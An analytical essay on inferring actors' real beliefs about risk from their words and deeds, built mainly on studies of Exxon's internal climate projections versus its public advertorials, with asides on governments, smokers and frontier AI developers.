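# Stated and revealed beliefs about risk: what climate change teaches about reading concern over AI

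## What words and deeds can show about a belief in risk

Climate change offers two well-documented cases of organisations whose statements about a danger did not match what they knew or did. In one, scientists at Exxon, the American oil company that became ExxonMobil in 1999, projected how far carbon dioxide would warm the planet. *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections* (Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes, 2023) found that most of their projections were accurate. In public, the company cast doubt on such projections. Geoffrey Supran, quoted in the Potsdam Institute's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), charges it with exaggerating uncertainties, criticising climate models and pretending not to know whether human-caused warming would be measurable. ExxonMobil rejects the accusation.

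Most governments show the opposite pattern. They have joined a treaty to limit warming, and their leaders call climate change a grave threat. Yet the world is heading for about 2.8°C of warming under current policies, and would still reach 2.6°C if every country fully met its latest pledge, according to the United Nations estimates in Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

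*Stated concern* is what a firm or government says about how serious a risk is. *Revealed belief* is what an observer infers from its actions about how serious it believes the risk to be. An actor shows an *ordinary gap* when it voices more concern than its actions match, as most governments do on climate. It shows an *inverse gap* when it privately knows of more risk than it admits in public, as Exxon did.

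Researchers need different evidence for each kind of gap. To find an inverse gap, they compare internal documents with public statements, and the internal documents usually include an explicit statement of belief. To find an ordinary gap, they compare public statements with conduct, and must then infer belief from conduct. This inference is harder, and it matters most for artificial intelligence (AI), where several companies warn that their technology could cause a catastrophe but continue to build it, and governments that have voiced similar fears promote it.

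### The dangers in question

Sunlight passes through the atmosphere fairly freely and warms the land and sea, which give off heat as infrared radiation. Carbon dioxide absorbs part of that radiation and sends some of it back down, so the surface has to warm before the planet loses as much energy as it receives. Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide faster than oceans and plants take it up, and much of it stays in the air for centuries. It also mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne emitted in Texas warms Bangladesh as much as a tonne emitted in Dhaka. When a government cuts emissions, its own country therefore bears the cost soon, while the benefit comes later and goes largely to other countries.

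The Paris Agreement, which governments adopted in 2015, aims to hold warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to strive for 1.5°C. Article 4 of the *Paris Agreement* requires each country to prepare and maintain successive national pledges, called nationally determined contributions (NDCs), "that it intends to achieve", and to pursue domestic measures to achieve them. Rajamani, in *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement*, describes the result as aspirational goals joined to "binding obligations of conduct". A country must submit a plan and work at it, but the treaty does not require it to meet the plan's target. This affects how much an observer can infer from a pledge, since a government can make one and miss it with little legal consequence.

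Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They broadly use "catastrophic risk" to mean harm on the scale of mass deaths or comparable destruction. The usual examples are a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, one that attacks vital computer networks, and one that escapes its operators' control. Some of the companies' leaders also worry about human extinction. Climate researchers can check old projections against decades of thermometer readings, but no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes, so an observer has less evidence for judging what a well-informed developer ought to believe.

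### Why an act does not reveal a belief by itself

In two Gallup polls, most smokers accepted that smoking is harmful, yet they still smoked. *Most U.S. Smokers Want to Quit, Have Tried Multiple Times* (Gallup, 2013) reports that 91% of American smokers agreed that smoking harms smokers and 79% that it causes lung cancer. Acceptance was lower in a later poll (Gallup, 2017), where barely eight in ten smokers called smoking at least somewhat harmful and another 10% played down the harm.

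*Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, 2024) reports that about two thirds of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit and that 53.3% had tried within the year, but that only 8.8% had recently succeeded. An observer who looked only at who still smoked would have mistaken many people who believed smoking was harmful for sceptics. Addiction explains much of the gap between wanting to quit and quitting. In the 2013 survey, 72% of smokers called themselves addicted, though Gallup points out that using the word may ease the discomfort of knowingly keeping up an unhealthy habit. Attempts to quit are better evidence of belief than either continued smoking or a claim of addiction, since a person who saw no harm in smoking would have much less reason to try to stop.

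Firms and governments do not have nicotine to contend with, but what they do also depends on more than what they believe. In a simplified form, an actor takes a precaution when

*p × L × r > c*

Here *p* is the probability the actor gives to the harm, which is its **belief**. *L* is the loss as the actor counts it, which reflects its **preferences**. A government that cares little about foreigners or people not yet born will give *L* a small value. *r* is the share of the risk that the actor's own precaution would remove, which depends on its **expectation** of what others will do. *c* is the cost of the precaution. An observer who sees no precaution learns only that the left-hand side is smaller than the right.

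Judging governments' beliefs by their deeds alone can be badly misleading, because a government that acts may think the harm much less likely than one that does nothing. Suppose two governments each face a possible loss of 100 and can take a precaution that costs 2. The first is 90% sure of the harm but expects every other country to carry on as before, so it thinks its own effort would remove only 1% of the risk. The precaution is worth 0.9 to it, so it does nothing. The second gives the harm only a 5% chance but thinks its effort would remove half the risk. The precaution is worth 2.5 to it, so it acts.

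Economists have studied this problem for decades. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski 2004) illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half. They may do so because they value fairness, as experimenters had inferred, or because they care only about money and fear a refusal. Manski calculates the best offer for each combination of two sets of preferences and three expectations about the other player. With $100 to divide, the best offers are as follows.

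| The proposer expects the chance of acceptance to rise | Offer if the proposer wants only the most money | Offer if the proposer weighs both players' payoffs equally |
|---|---|---|
| from one half at $0 to certainty at $50 | $25 | $50 |
| from zero at $0 to certainty at $50 | $50 | $50 |
| from zero at $0 to certainty at $100 | $50 | $67 |

The selfish proposer in the bottom row keeps 100 − *c* dollars if the other player accepts an offer of *c* dollars, and believes the chance of acceptance is *c*/100. The proposer's expected payoff is the product of the two, which is largest when *c* is 50. Four of the six types make this same even offer, so an experimenter who sees only the offer cannot tell which of the four types made it.

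Manski's other example is closer to the mistake that an observer of climate or AI policy is likely to make. If young people ignore their own ability when they forecast what a degree would earn them, a researcher who assumes they consider it may wrongly conclude from their choices that they don't care about the returns to schooling. Here a wrong assumption about beliefs leads to a wrong conclusion about preferences, but the reverse can also happen. Someone who assumes that a government cares as much about the year 2100 as about the next election will mistake its indifference for disbelief. Similarly, anyone who judged Exxon by the oil it kept selling might have concluded that its scientists expected no serious warming.

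The phrase "revealed belief" adapts the older "revealed preference". *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces the theory to a 1938 paper in which the economist Paul Samuelson tried to rid economics of unobservable notions such as utility and rely only on observed choices. The strongest version of the theory holds that a preference is just a pattern in choices. Beck rejects this, partly because inferring a preference correctly requires knowing what the chooser believed. Beck borrows an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which a diner called Sam eats a full spoon of wasabi because she mistakes it for avocado cream. Someone who concluded from this that Sam likes wasabi would make poor predictions about what she will choose to eat next.

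Beck's second objection also applies to beliefs. If a preference were only a pattern of choices, it could not explain those choices, because nothing causes itself. Similarly, if "disbelief in climate change" were only another name for weak climate policy, a government's disbelief could not explain why its policy is weak. A revealed belief must therefore be something an observer infers from conduct as a possible cause of it, and the observer can be wrong.

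It is harder to say what a belief is when the actor is an organisation, which has no single mind. Functionalism offers one workable answer, that a mental state is defined by the causal role it plays and not by what it is made of. Beck discusses functionalism as a rival account of preferences in economics and does not extend it to organisations, but the extension is natural enough. In this sense, a company believes an estimate to the extent that the estimate shapes its budgets, designs and forecasts. If a scientist writes a memo and nobody with authority uses it, the memo is good evidence of what the scientist believed but weaker evidence of what the company believed.

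### How much to learn from a statement or an act

Manski concludes that choices alone are too thin a basis for studying decisions under uncertainty, and proposes asking people directly for their probabilities. That is sensible advice for a household survey, where respondents usually have little to gain by misleading the interviewer. A company with investors, regulators and possible plaintiffs listening has a good deal to gain. Its words need weighing in the same way as its deeds, and one rule serves for both:

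*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1. The prior odds are the observer's odds, before the new evidence, that the actor holds the belief, and the posterior odds are what those odds should be afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how probable the statement or act is if the actor holds the belief, divided by how probable it is if the actor does not. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, relates these three quantities in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule.

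Strong evidence for a belief can still leave it unlikely if it seemed very unlikely at the outset, as the encyclopedia's running example shows. An American picked at random from those alive on 1 January 2000 had about a 0.9% chance of dying during the year. People who died that year were about ten times as likely to be 75 or older as people who survived it, so learning that the person was that old raises the odds of death about tenfold. The probability is still only 8.2%.

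Much public speech about risk has a likelihood ratio close to 1. For example, a minister at a climate summit might call warming a grave threat whether or not the minister believed it, because voters and allied governments expect to hear it. The statement is then equally probable in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the odds that the minister believes it do not change. The minister may be sincere, but the listener cannot tell from the speech, even after hearing it at ten more summits. Exxon's public doubts about warming raise the same difficulty, since an oil company might voice them because it was unconvinced or because it was convinced and wanted to protect its sales.

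A ratio below 1 counts against the belief, though sometimes not by enough to overturn it. In the 2017 poll, 10% of smokers played down the harm of smoking, compared with 2% to 3% of everyone else. Seeing someone smoke should therefore make an observer somewhat less confident that the person accepts the medical evidence, but the observer starts out so confident that acceptance remains the better guess.

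For a firm or a government, the hard part is usually estimating the ratio, because it depends on what a believer would have done, and so on the losses, costs and expectations in the earlier inequality. A believer would very likely take a precaution that is cheap and works even if nobody else takes it, so there is good reason to doubt the belief of an actor that neglects one. If a precaution is expensive and achieves little unless rivals join in, believers and doubters may both decline it, so a refusal reveals little about what the actor believes. The most useful evidence tends to be something that an unconvinced actor would have had little reason to say or do, such as an admission that costs it money or an internal plan that assumes the danger is real.

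An actor whose deeds fall short of its words may not believe what it says. Or it may believe it but put a low value on the people at risk, find the remedy too expensive, or see no point in acting while others hold back. Any of these can produce the same gap, but they call for different responses. Accusing a government of lying, for example, won't get it to act if it is waiting for its neighbours to act first. When does a gap between words and deeds show insincerity?

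## What Exxon's scientists projected, and how accurate they were

Exxon's scientists wrote down how much warming they expected, so an observer does not have to start from the company's actions. In July 1977 one of the scientists, James Black, briefed the Exxon Corporation Management Committee on the greenhouse effect. *The Greenhouse Effect* (Black, 1978) is an updated text of that talk. Black wrote that the best climate model then available predicted that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm most of the earth by 2 to 3°C, and the poles by two or three times as much. He cautioned that climate models were still primitive and that some biologists blamed the clearing of forests for part or all of the rise in carbon dioxide. He also reported the view of a recent scientific workshop that humanity had five to ten years to find out how serious the effect was. Its participants thought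 it premature to limit fossil fuels in the meantime, but advised against encouraging their use.

In November 1982, Glaser (1982) sent a second briefing, *CO2 "Greenhouse" Effect*, widely to Exxon managers and told them not to distribute it outside the company. The *Affidavit of Justin Anderson*, which a lawyer for ExxonMobil filed in a Massachusetts lawsuit in 2020, reproduces the text. Exxon's staff expected carbon dioxide to double around 2090, and their best estimate was that this could warm the planet by 1.3 to 3.1°C. They wrote that limiting the effect would require major cuts in fossil fuel burning. They also wrote that there was no unambiguous evidence yet that the earth was warming, that serious problems were unlikely before the late 21st century, and that significant changes in energy use would be "premature".

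Exxon's scientists had by then tested one of the better arguments for expecting little warming. Reginald Newell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had proposed that evaporation keeps tropical seas at a nearly constant temperature, which might greatly reduce global warming. In a September 1982 letter that Anderson also reproduces, Exxon's Roger Cohen reported that the company's researchers had put this mechanism into a simple climate model. The equator warmed less, but extra warming at the poles offset this, so average global warming stayed within the range most scientists expected.

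### Finding and testing the projections

Rahmstorf and colleagues searched 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed papers from 1982 to 2014. They kept every document that projected both temperature and the carbon dioxide or other influences driving it over time. Seven internal memos and five published papers qualified, and these contained 16 projections made between 1977 and 2003. The internal documents came from public archives that ExxonMobil, the news organisation InsideClimate News and the Climate Investigations Center had assembled, so the company's files may hold other projections that did better or worse.

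Twelve of the 16 projections came from models that company scientists built or ran. One appeared in the 1982 briefing, and Exxon's planning department seems to have produced it alone. Seven came from a 1985 model of how the oceans delay warming by storing heat, which was developed with Martin Hoffert of New York University. Four came from a later model, also developed with academics, that added the carbon cycle and other greenhouse gases. The remaining four projections repeated outsiders' work, including one from a 2001 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

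The first test compared projected and observed warming per decade. Rahmstorf and colleagues fitted a straight line to each projection, from its year of publication to 2019 or to the projection's last year if that came sooner. They fitted another line to the average of five records of observed temperatures. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two slopes included zero.

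A model can fail this test even if it represents the climate well, because whoever runs it must also guess how much coal, oil and gas people will burn. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, had dealt with the problem by adding a second test, which Rahmstorf and colleagues adopted. It compares warming with *radiative forcing*, the change in the planet's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other influences cause, in watts per square metre. Where a document gave only carbon dioxide levels, the forcing follows from

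*ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀)*

where *C₀* is the concentration at the start and *C* the concentration later. A doubling gives about 3.7 watts per square metre, so the warming that a projection implies for a doubling is

*3.7 × ΔT / ΔF*

with *ΔT* the projected warming. Suppose a model has carbon dioxide rising from 340 to 410 parts per million and the planet warming by 0.6°C. The forcing is about 1.0, and the implied warming for a doubling is 2.2°C. If people then burn less fuel than expected, so that the forcing reaches only 0.5 and the planet warms by 0.3°C, the projection was twice too high on the first test. On the second it was exactly right, because 3.7 × 0.3 / 0.5 is also 2.2. The study applied the same idea to whole series of years by fitting a line of temperature against forcing.

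Both tests give only a pass or a fail. The skill score measures how close a projection came:

*skill = 1 − (error of the projection / error of a forecast of no change)*

If the planet warms by 0.20°C per decade and a model projected 0.25°C, the model's error is 0.05°C and the error of a no-change forecast is 0.20°C, so the model's skill is 75%. A projection of 0.45°C has an error of 0.25°C, which is larger than the no-change forecast's error, so its skill is −25%. The standard is lenient in one respect, since a model that projected only half of the warming would still score 50%.

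### How the projections did

The projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade. The 18 academic and government projections from 1970 to 2007 that Hausfather and colleagues assessed averaged 0.19 ± 0.03°C. Ten of the company's 16 projections (63%) passed the first test, and 12 passed the second. Rahmstorf and colleagues also count projections from the same graph or table as one, which gives 10 of 12 (83%) passing the first test and 9 of 12 passing the second. Grouping them makes sense because the seven projections from the 1985 model share the same physics and differ mainly in the emissions they assume, so they are not seven independent successes.

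The skill scores support much the same conclusion. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the scores of the three scenarios that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988.

| Projections | Mean skill, warming per decade | Mean skill, warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 that company scientists reported | 67% | 67% |
| The 12 from in-house models | 72% | 75% |
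| 18 academic and government projections | 69% | 69% |
| Hansen's three scenarios (range) | 38% to 66% | 28% to 81% |

Rahmstorf and colleagues call the in-house models especially skilful, but their lead over the borrowed projections comes almost entirely from one bad borrowed projection, the 1977 graph. The other three borrowed projections average 76% on the first measure and 73% on the second. The comparison with Hansen is also not quite like for like, because some of the company's projections date from 1994 or later, when there were more data and fewer years to forecast.

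The bad result was a graph that Black had shown to management, which the study pairs with Exxon's *Controlling Atmospheric CO2* (1979), the work of a summer employee. The graph projected far too much warming. Its skill was −22% on the first measure (the published table omits the minus sign, but the interval beside it, −55 to −4, and the overall mean fit only a negative number). Its skill fell to −49% on the second measure, which allows for emissions, so an overestimate of fuel use cannot be the main explanation. A more likely explanation is that the model behind the graph gave the ocean no capacity to store heat, as Black noted. Real oceans absorb heat, which slows warming at the surface. By 1980 Exxon's staff were reporting that this might delay the expected warming by a few decades.

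Other misses were milder. The planning department's 1982 projection scored 82% for warming per decade but narrowly failed the first test. It had no uncertainty range, and projections with wide ranges pass more easily. A high-emissions case from 1985 scored only 28% on the first measure but 92% on the second, so its model responded to carbon dioxide about as the real climate did, but its assumed emissions were too high. Cases like this show why the study needed more than one measure. The central case in the same paper scored 99% and 89%. Of the six projections that failed the first test, four forecast too little warming and two too much. After the correction for forcing, all the graphs and tables that failed overestimated the warming.

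Some of the success was luck. Many early projections included only carbon dioxide, although other greenhouse gases also warm the planet and pollution particles cool it. Those two influences roughly cancelled out, so omitting both caused little error. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, calls the accuracy of the best early academic projection, from 1972, "somewhat fortuitous", but concludes that the models did well mostly for the right reasons. The same is probably true of Exxon's, since several models with different designs produced similar results.

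### When the warming would show, and how much carbon was too much

Exxon's scientists also estimated when human-caused warming would stand out from the climate's natural variation. Rahmstorf and colleagues found such estimates in ten internal reports and one published paper from 1979 to 1985, with a median of 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC announced in 1995 that it had detected a human influence on global temperature. The match is good but looser than the median suggests, because Rahmstorf and colleagues had to infer a year from the wording of each document, and some documents were much less definite. According to the 1982 briefing, detection was unlikely before 1995 and might have to wait until at least 2020 if the models had exaggerated the warming.

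Exxon's scientists were also roughly right about the carbon budget, the amount of carbon people can still emit while keeping warming below 2°C. Five of their studies between 1982 and 2005 imply a budget of 251 to 716 billion tonnes of carbon for 2015 to 2100. A more recent estimate of 442 to 651 billion tonnes falls inside that range but is less than half as wide.

Black sided with the majority of researchers in the 1970s, not with those who thought an ice age might be coming. One slide showed carbon dioxide making the earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. The slide's timescale was too long to read off a warming rate per decade, so it is not among the 16 projections, but a modern simulation gives a similar result.

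Rahmstorf and colleagues put the uncertainty of the company's projections at ±21%, against ±16% for the academic ones, and argue that Exxon's scientists did not particularly emphasise uncertainty when they briefed management. The percentages are weak support for that argument because they measure how precisely each set of projections determines its average, not how much doubt the scientists expressed. The range in the 1982 briefing, 1.3 to 3.1°C for a doubling of CO2, extends about 40% either side of its midpoint. Even this wider range excludes zero warming, and the study found no document in which a company scientist suggested that human-caused warming would not happen.

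### What the accuracy proves

The study's authors have ties to the legal fight over what Exxon knew. A grant from the Rockefeller Family Fund supported Supran, and Harvard funds supported Oreskes. Both have given unpaid help to groups fighting climate change, including briefing lawyers and co-writing court briefs. Oreskes has also been a paid consultant for Sher Edling, a law firm that has sued ExxonMobil. The firm says this work came to 3.5 hours in 2017, according to Scientific American's *Exxon’s Own Models Predicted Global Warming* (2023), and the authors say it had no part in the study. The project began after Rahmstorf laid one company graph over the temperature record and tweeted how well it fitted. Starting from a known success risked biasing the selection towards others like it, but the authors included every projection they could find, including the 1977 failure. They also used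 tests that other researchers had already published, and made their data and code public. Their ties are a better reason for caution about their conclusions than about their numbers.

The numbers don't fully support some of those conclusions. In a conference abstract, Rahmstorf and colleagues write that by the 1980s the company "already knew" how much warming its products were likely to cause. But the projections were for the whole world's emissions, and Exxon's products accounted for only part of them. More importantly, the scores compare old projections with thermometer readings up to 2019, which nobody had in 1982. A manager who read that year's briefing had a best estimate, a wide range around it, a list of things the models left out, and the knowledge that most outside experts broadly agreed. That was good reason to think substantial warming was likely, but not to be certain how much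 would occur or when.

Whether Exxon's managers believed a projection is a separate question from whether it was accurate. A manager could have accepted the 1977 graph, which projected too much warming, or dismissed the 1985 paper, which was nearly perfect. To judge what the people in charge believed, we need to know whether they received the estimates and took them seriously. They certainly received some, since Black spoke to the Management Committee and Glaser's briefing went to managers. It is less clear whether they took them seriously. Garvey (2019), a former Exxon researcher, told Congress that the company was concerned enough about carbon dioxide to commit to a significant research effort in 1978. Exxon would have had little reason to do so if it thought the danger was imaginary, but it might well have funded the research if it was merely unsure. Garvey later told Scientific American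 that the scientists did good work and the corporate board did not listen.

Five of the twelve documents, containing half of the 16 projections, were published papers that anyone with access to a technical library could have read. Cohen's 1982 letter came with a timetable for presenting and publishing the company's results, and in it he warned that withholding them would breach Exxon's own principles of honesty. The company's scientists shared their main findings with other scientists. If Exxon had an inverse gap, it was between what its scientists wrote for managers and other specialists and what the company told everyone else.

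## What Exxon told the public, and the dispute over what the company knew

From 1972 to 2001, Mobil, and then ExxonMobil after the 1999 merger, bought space every Thursday on the opinion page of *The New York Times* for advertorials, advertisements written to read like opinion articles. Each cost about $31,000 in 2016 dollars, at a discounted rate, and could reach millions of readers. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) compared the advertorials on climate with what the companies' staff wrote for managers and for other scientists.

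### Memos, papers and advertorials compared

Supran and Oreskes gathered 187 documents: 32 internal ones, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 36 advertorials, and 47 other items such as speeches, pamphlets and conference papers. They searched each document for passages on whether warming is real and human-caused, whether it would do harm, and whether anyone could stop it at a bearable cost. They classified passages on the first question as explicit acceptance of human-caused warming, implied acceptance, no position or doubt. They then gave each document an overall label based on all its passages.

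Scientists had good reason for doubt in the early years, so Supran and Oreskes disregarded doubts about whether the world was warming in documents from 1990 or before, and doubts about whether people were the cause in documents up to 1995. They chose the years in which they believe the IPCC first reached each conclusion. In Exxon's 1982 briefing, for example, this excludes the doubt about whether warming had begun but keeps the estimate of how much was to come.

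One of the two coded every document, and both independently coded a random sample of 36. They agreed on 89% of the overall labels. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.85, on a scale where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The table's third and fourth columns give shares of the documents that took a position. The rest of those documents either mixed acceptance with doubt or expressed only doubt that counts as reasonable under the allowance.

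| Kind of document | Took a position on human-caused warming | Accepted it | Only doubted it | Doubted it was solvable (share of all documents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 47 of 72 | 83% | 2% | 3% |
| Internal documents | 20 of 32 | 80% | 5% at most | 9% |
| Other publications | 35 of 47 | 66% | 17% | 19% |
| Advertorials | 26 of 36 | 12% | 81% | 64% |

The 80% figure for internal documents depends heavily on the allowance. Without it, only 3 of the 18 internal documents accept human-caused warming outright, 11 mix acceptance with doubt, and 4 express only doubt. The contrast with the advertorials remains if we count every document that accepts human-caused warming at least in part, which gives 14 of 18 internal documents (78%) and 5 of 26 advertorials (19%).

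The contrast is weaker on whether warming would be serious. Of the advertorials with a position, 62% expressed only doubt, while nearly half of the internal documents with a position were mixed. Supran and Oreskes call the difference between document types significant, but their test gives a p-value of 0.11, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Timing is a bigger problem, because the advertorials date from 1989 to 2004 and only four of the 20 internal documents that took a position are that recent. Most of the 20 show what Exxon's staff thought around 1980, which is poor evidence of what a manager thought when approving an advertorial in 2000. The scientific papers are a better comparison because company scientists kept publishing them throughout the period. In 2004, for instance, they published papers on how carbon dioxide from human activity contributes to warming and on how to dispose of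 the gas. In an advertorial that year, ExxonMobil told readers that scientific uncertainties still limited the ability to determine the human role in recent climate change.

### How the companies came to advertise doubt

Exxon's staff saw early on that climate research could help the company's reputation. In a 1978 memo requesting a scientific team, they mentioned the research's "great public relations value". In 1980, with advice from outside consultants, they drew up a communications plan aimed at opinion leaders who were not scientists. None of this was deceptive in itself, since a company can do honest research and hope for credit.

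By 1988 Exxon's aim had changed. In a strategy memo that year, Exxon staff proposed that the company "emphasize the uncertainty" in scientific conclusions about an enhanced greenhouse effect. The memo is strong evidence that Exxon planned its message, but weaker evidence that it disbelieved it, since a sincere doubter would stress uncertainty too. Supran and Oreskes link the memo to the climate advertorials that began in 1989, but Mobil ran those, and Exxon and Mobil were still competitors.

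Mobil's own records are more damaging to the company. *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) quotes a 1983 status report in which Mobil staff wrote that a doubling of carbon dioxide might warm the planet by 1.7 to 3.3°C, and that public alarm might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. The staff also noted considerable uncertainty, which was fair at the time. In 1995 Mobil helped write a primer for the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that lobbied against emissions limits. The primer concluded that the contrarian theories of the time did not make a convincing case against the standard account of greenhouse warming. Two years later, as governments prepared to negotiate the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut emissions, Mobil told newspaper readers that nobody yet knew what role man-made greenhouse gases might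 play in warming the planet.

Exxon also expressed doubt under its own name. In a 1996 pamphlet it called the effect of greenhouse gas emissions on climate an "unproven theory". In April 1998 a team that included an Exxon lobbyist, working with the American Petroleum Institute, the main US oil trade association, drafted a *Global Climate Science Communications* plan. The team defined victory as the point when average citizens recognised uncertainties in climate science and those uncertainties had become conventional wisdom. Success by this definition did not depend on what further research might find.

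After the merger, ExxonMobil's chief executives themselves expressed doubt about climate science. Supran and Oreskes collected their statements in a 2020 addendum to their first study. Lee Raymond, who led ExxonMobil until the end of 2005, said in 2002 that "we in ExxonMobil do not believe" science had demonstrated the link between fossil fuels and warming. A year earlier, the IPCC had attributed most of the warming of the previous 50 years to human activities, in a summary that the company's main climate scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, had helped to write.

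Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, conceded more. In 2010 he told Congress that greenhouse gases from industry contribute to climate change, but added that no available model was competent to predict it. In 2015 he said that nobody really knew how the climate would differ between carbon dioxide levels of 450 and 600 parts per million, because the models were not good enough. By then, models that Exxon's scientists had run in the 1980s had predicted three decades of warming fairly well.

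Documents from Tillerson's years as chief executive, which *The Wall Street Journal* obtained in 2023, suggest that some of the doubt he and other executives expressed in public was real. According to Michigan Public's *Exxon minimized climate change internally after conceding that fossil fuels cause it* (2023), executives continued to question among themselves the dangers of climate change and the need to cut oil and gas use. An executive who secretly accepted the science would have had less reason to argue against it in private than in public, so the documents are some evidence that the executives weren't hiding a settled belief. The evidence is not very strong, because senior people in an industry that is often sued know that a court may one day read what they write.

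### From doubt to "risk"

The open doubt faded from the advertorials after 2004, with a few exceptions in 2007, but ExxonMobil did not announce that it had changed its mind. From 2005 onwards, 15 advertorials accepted human-caused warming, 14 of them only by implication, mostly by describing ways to reduce emissions.

Supran and Oreskes (2021), in *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil’s climate change communications*, used software to compare the words in 76 advertorials with those in the internal documents and scientific papers from the first study. They scored each word from 0 to 1 according to one set's share of its use, corrected for the sets' different lengths. A second statistic tested whether a difference was larger than chance would produce. They also used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together, and then read the advertorials to see what arguments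 those words were used to make.

The advertorials from before the merger use "risk" or "risks" three times, only once about the climate. From 2000, the companies' advertorials mention the risks of climate change or greenhouse gases 46 times, or about once per advertorial, roughly ten times the rate in an average *New York Times* article. At first the word appeared alongside open doubt; later advertorials still used the word but no longer expressed that doubt. The term "global warming" almost disappeared over the same period. Mobil had used "climate change" three times as often as "global warming", and for ExxonMobil the ratio was 34 to one.

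The advertorials also shifted attention from the companies that sell fuel to the people who burn it. "Fossil fuel combustion" appears 48 times in the internal documents and once in the advertorials, where the usual subject is the public's energy needs. In 2007 the company advised readers to heat their homes efficiently, improve their cars' mileage and check their household emissions online. Supran and Oreskes acknowledge that consumer demand is part of the problem, but they object to what the company left out.

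Supran and Oreskes compare ExxonMobil's talk of risk with the tobacco industry's. In 1996 the cigarette maker Reynolds instructed new staff to tell reporters that smoking was a risk factor for disease but not a proven cause. With this wording, the industry could answer the charge that it had failed to warn smokers without admitting that its product was deadly. The journalist Steve Coll, whom Supran and Oreskes quote, reports that ExxonMobil made a similar calculation in the mid-2000s. The company wanted to move closer to the scientific consensus without conceding that it had ever been wrong, because a concession might invite lawsuits.

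"Risk" is a normal word for harm that may or may not come, and climate scientists use it routinely. A company might use it whether or not it accepted the science, so the word alone is weak evidence of what the company believed. An exchange in ExxonMobil's 2005 corporate citizenship report is more informative. A member of the public asked why the company would not recognise that climate change was real, and ExxonMobil replied that it recognised the *risk* of climate change. The company chose not to say yes, though the only consequences of doing so would have been legal and political.

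### ExxonMobil's defence

ExxonMobil denies that it misled anyone. It points out that its scientists published their research, and says that they knew only what other scientists knew. It accuses its critics of cherry-picking documents and of presenting well-meant internal debates as a disinformation campaign.

Supran and Oreskes agree that the company did not suppress climate science. Their question was what it told people who do not read journals. The median peer-reviewed publication in their collection had 21 citations, which suggests a readership in the tens or hundreds. Sound papers with so few readers do not correct misleading advertisements in a national newspaper.

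They also accept that Exxon's researchers, in the company's phrase, "mirrored global understanding". This is a good answer to the claim that Exxon had secret proof of global warming, but it makes the advertorials harder to defend. If the company's scientists shared the consensus, the company was publicly disputing a view that its own experts held.

Other companies had similar knowledge. Shell's staff calculated in a confidential 1988 report that the company's products had produced about 4% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1984. The historians Christophe Bonneuil, Pierre-Louis Choquet and Benjamin Franta found in 2021 that staff at the French company Total had read warnings about warming by 1971, and that the company had begun to encourage doubt by the late 1980s. The head of an American coal research body wrote in a trade journal in 1966 that ice caps could melt and cities could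 flood. E&E News reported in 2020 that scientists at General Motors and Ford had studied the problem from the 1960s, decades before both carmakers backed groups that opposed action on it. Exxon stands out mainly for how much research it did and how many of its documents became public.

Exxon clearly did debate the science internally. Many of the early memos set out both the likely warming and the reasons for caution, and Tillerson's colleagues were still arguing decades later. But the advertorials between 1989 and 2004 overwhelmingly presented one side of that debate, and some misused evidence. In 2000 ExxonMobil printed a graph of past sea temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, a part of the North Atlantic, under the title "Unsettled Science". Lloyd Keigwin, the oceanographer whose data it used, called this "very misleading", because one patch of ocean doesn't represent the whole planet.

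The charge that the documents were selectively chosen is stronger. Reporters and campaigners chose many of the documents that became public, and nobody outside ExxonMobil can tell how typical they are. But 22 of the 32 internal documents in the 2017 study were ones the company had offered in its defence, inviting people to read them all and decide.

Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, raised two further objections in *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020), which Inside Climate News summarises in *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*. He objected that the study covered under 3% of the advertorials, a set that the environmental group Greenpeace had picked, and that it used Mobil's advertising as evidence against Exxon.

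Supran and Oreskes addressed the sampling complaint in their addendum. They searched newspaper archives for advertisements by either company and checked 1,448 of them. Most had nothing to do with climate. Among those from 1989 to 2004 that took a position on human-caused warming, 28 of 39 (72%) expressed only doubt, compared with 81% in Greenpeace's smaller collection, which had therefore slightly exaggerated the pattern. Across 1972 to 2009, the figure falls to 51% because the later advertorials mostly imply acceptance.

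Swarup's complaint about Mobil was fair, and it weakens some of the study's best examples. A 1996 Mobil advertorial claimed that cooling from particles offset the warming from greenhouse gases. Supran and Oreskes set this against a 1985 report in which scientists found a similar argument unconvincing, but those scientists worked for Exxon, then a separate company. Later evidence largely makes up for this weakness. From 2000 to 2004, after the companies merged, 12 of the 16 ExxonMobil advertorials that took a position (75%) cast doubt on human-caused warming, while the company's scientists kept publishing papers that accepted it.

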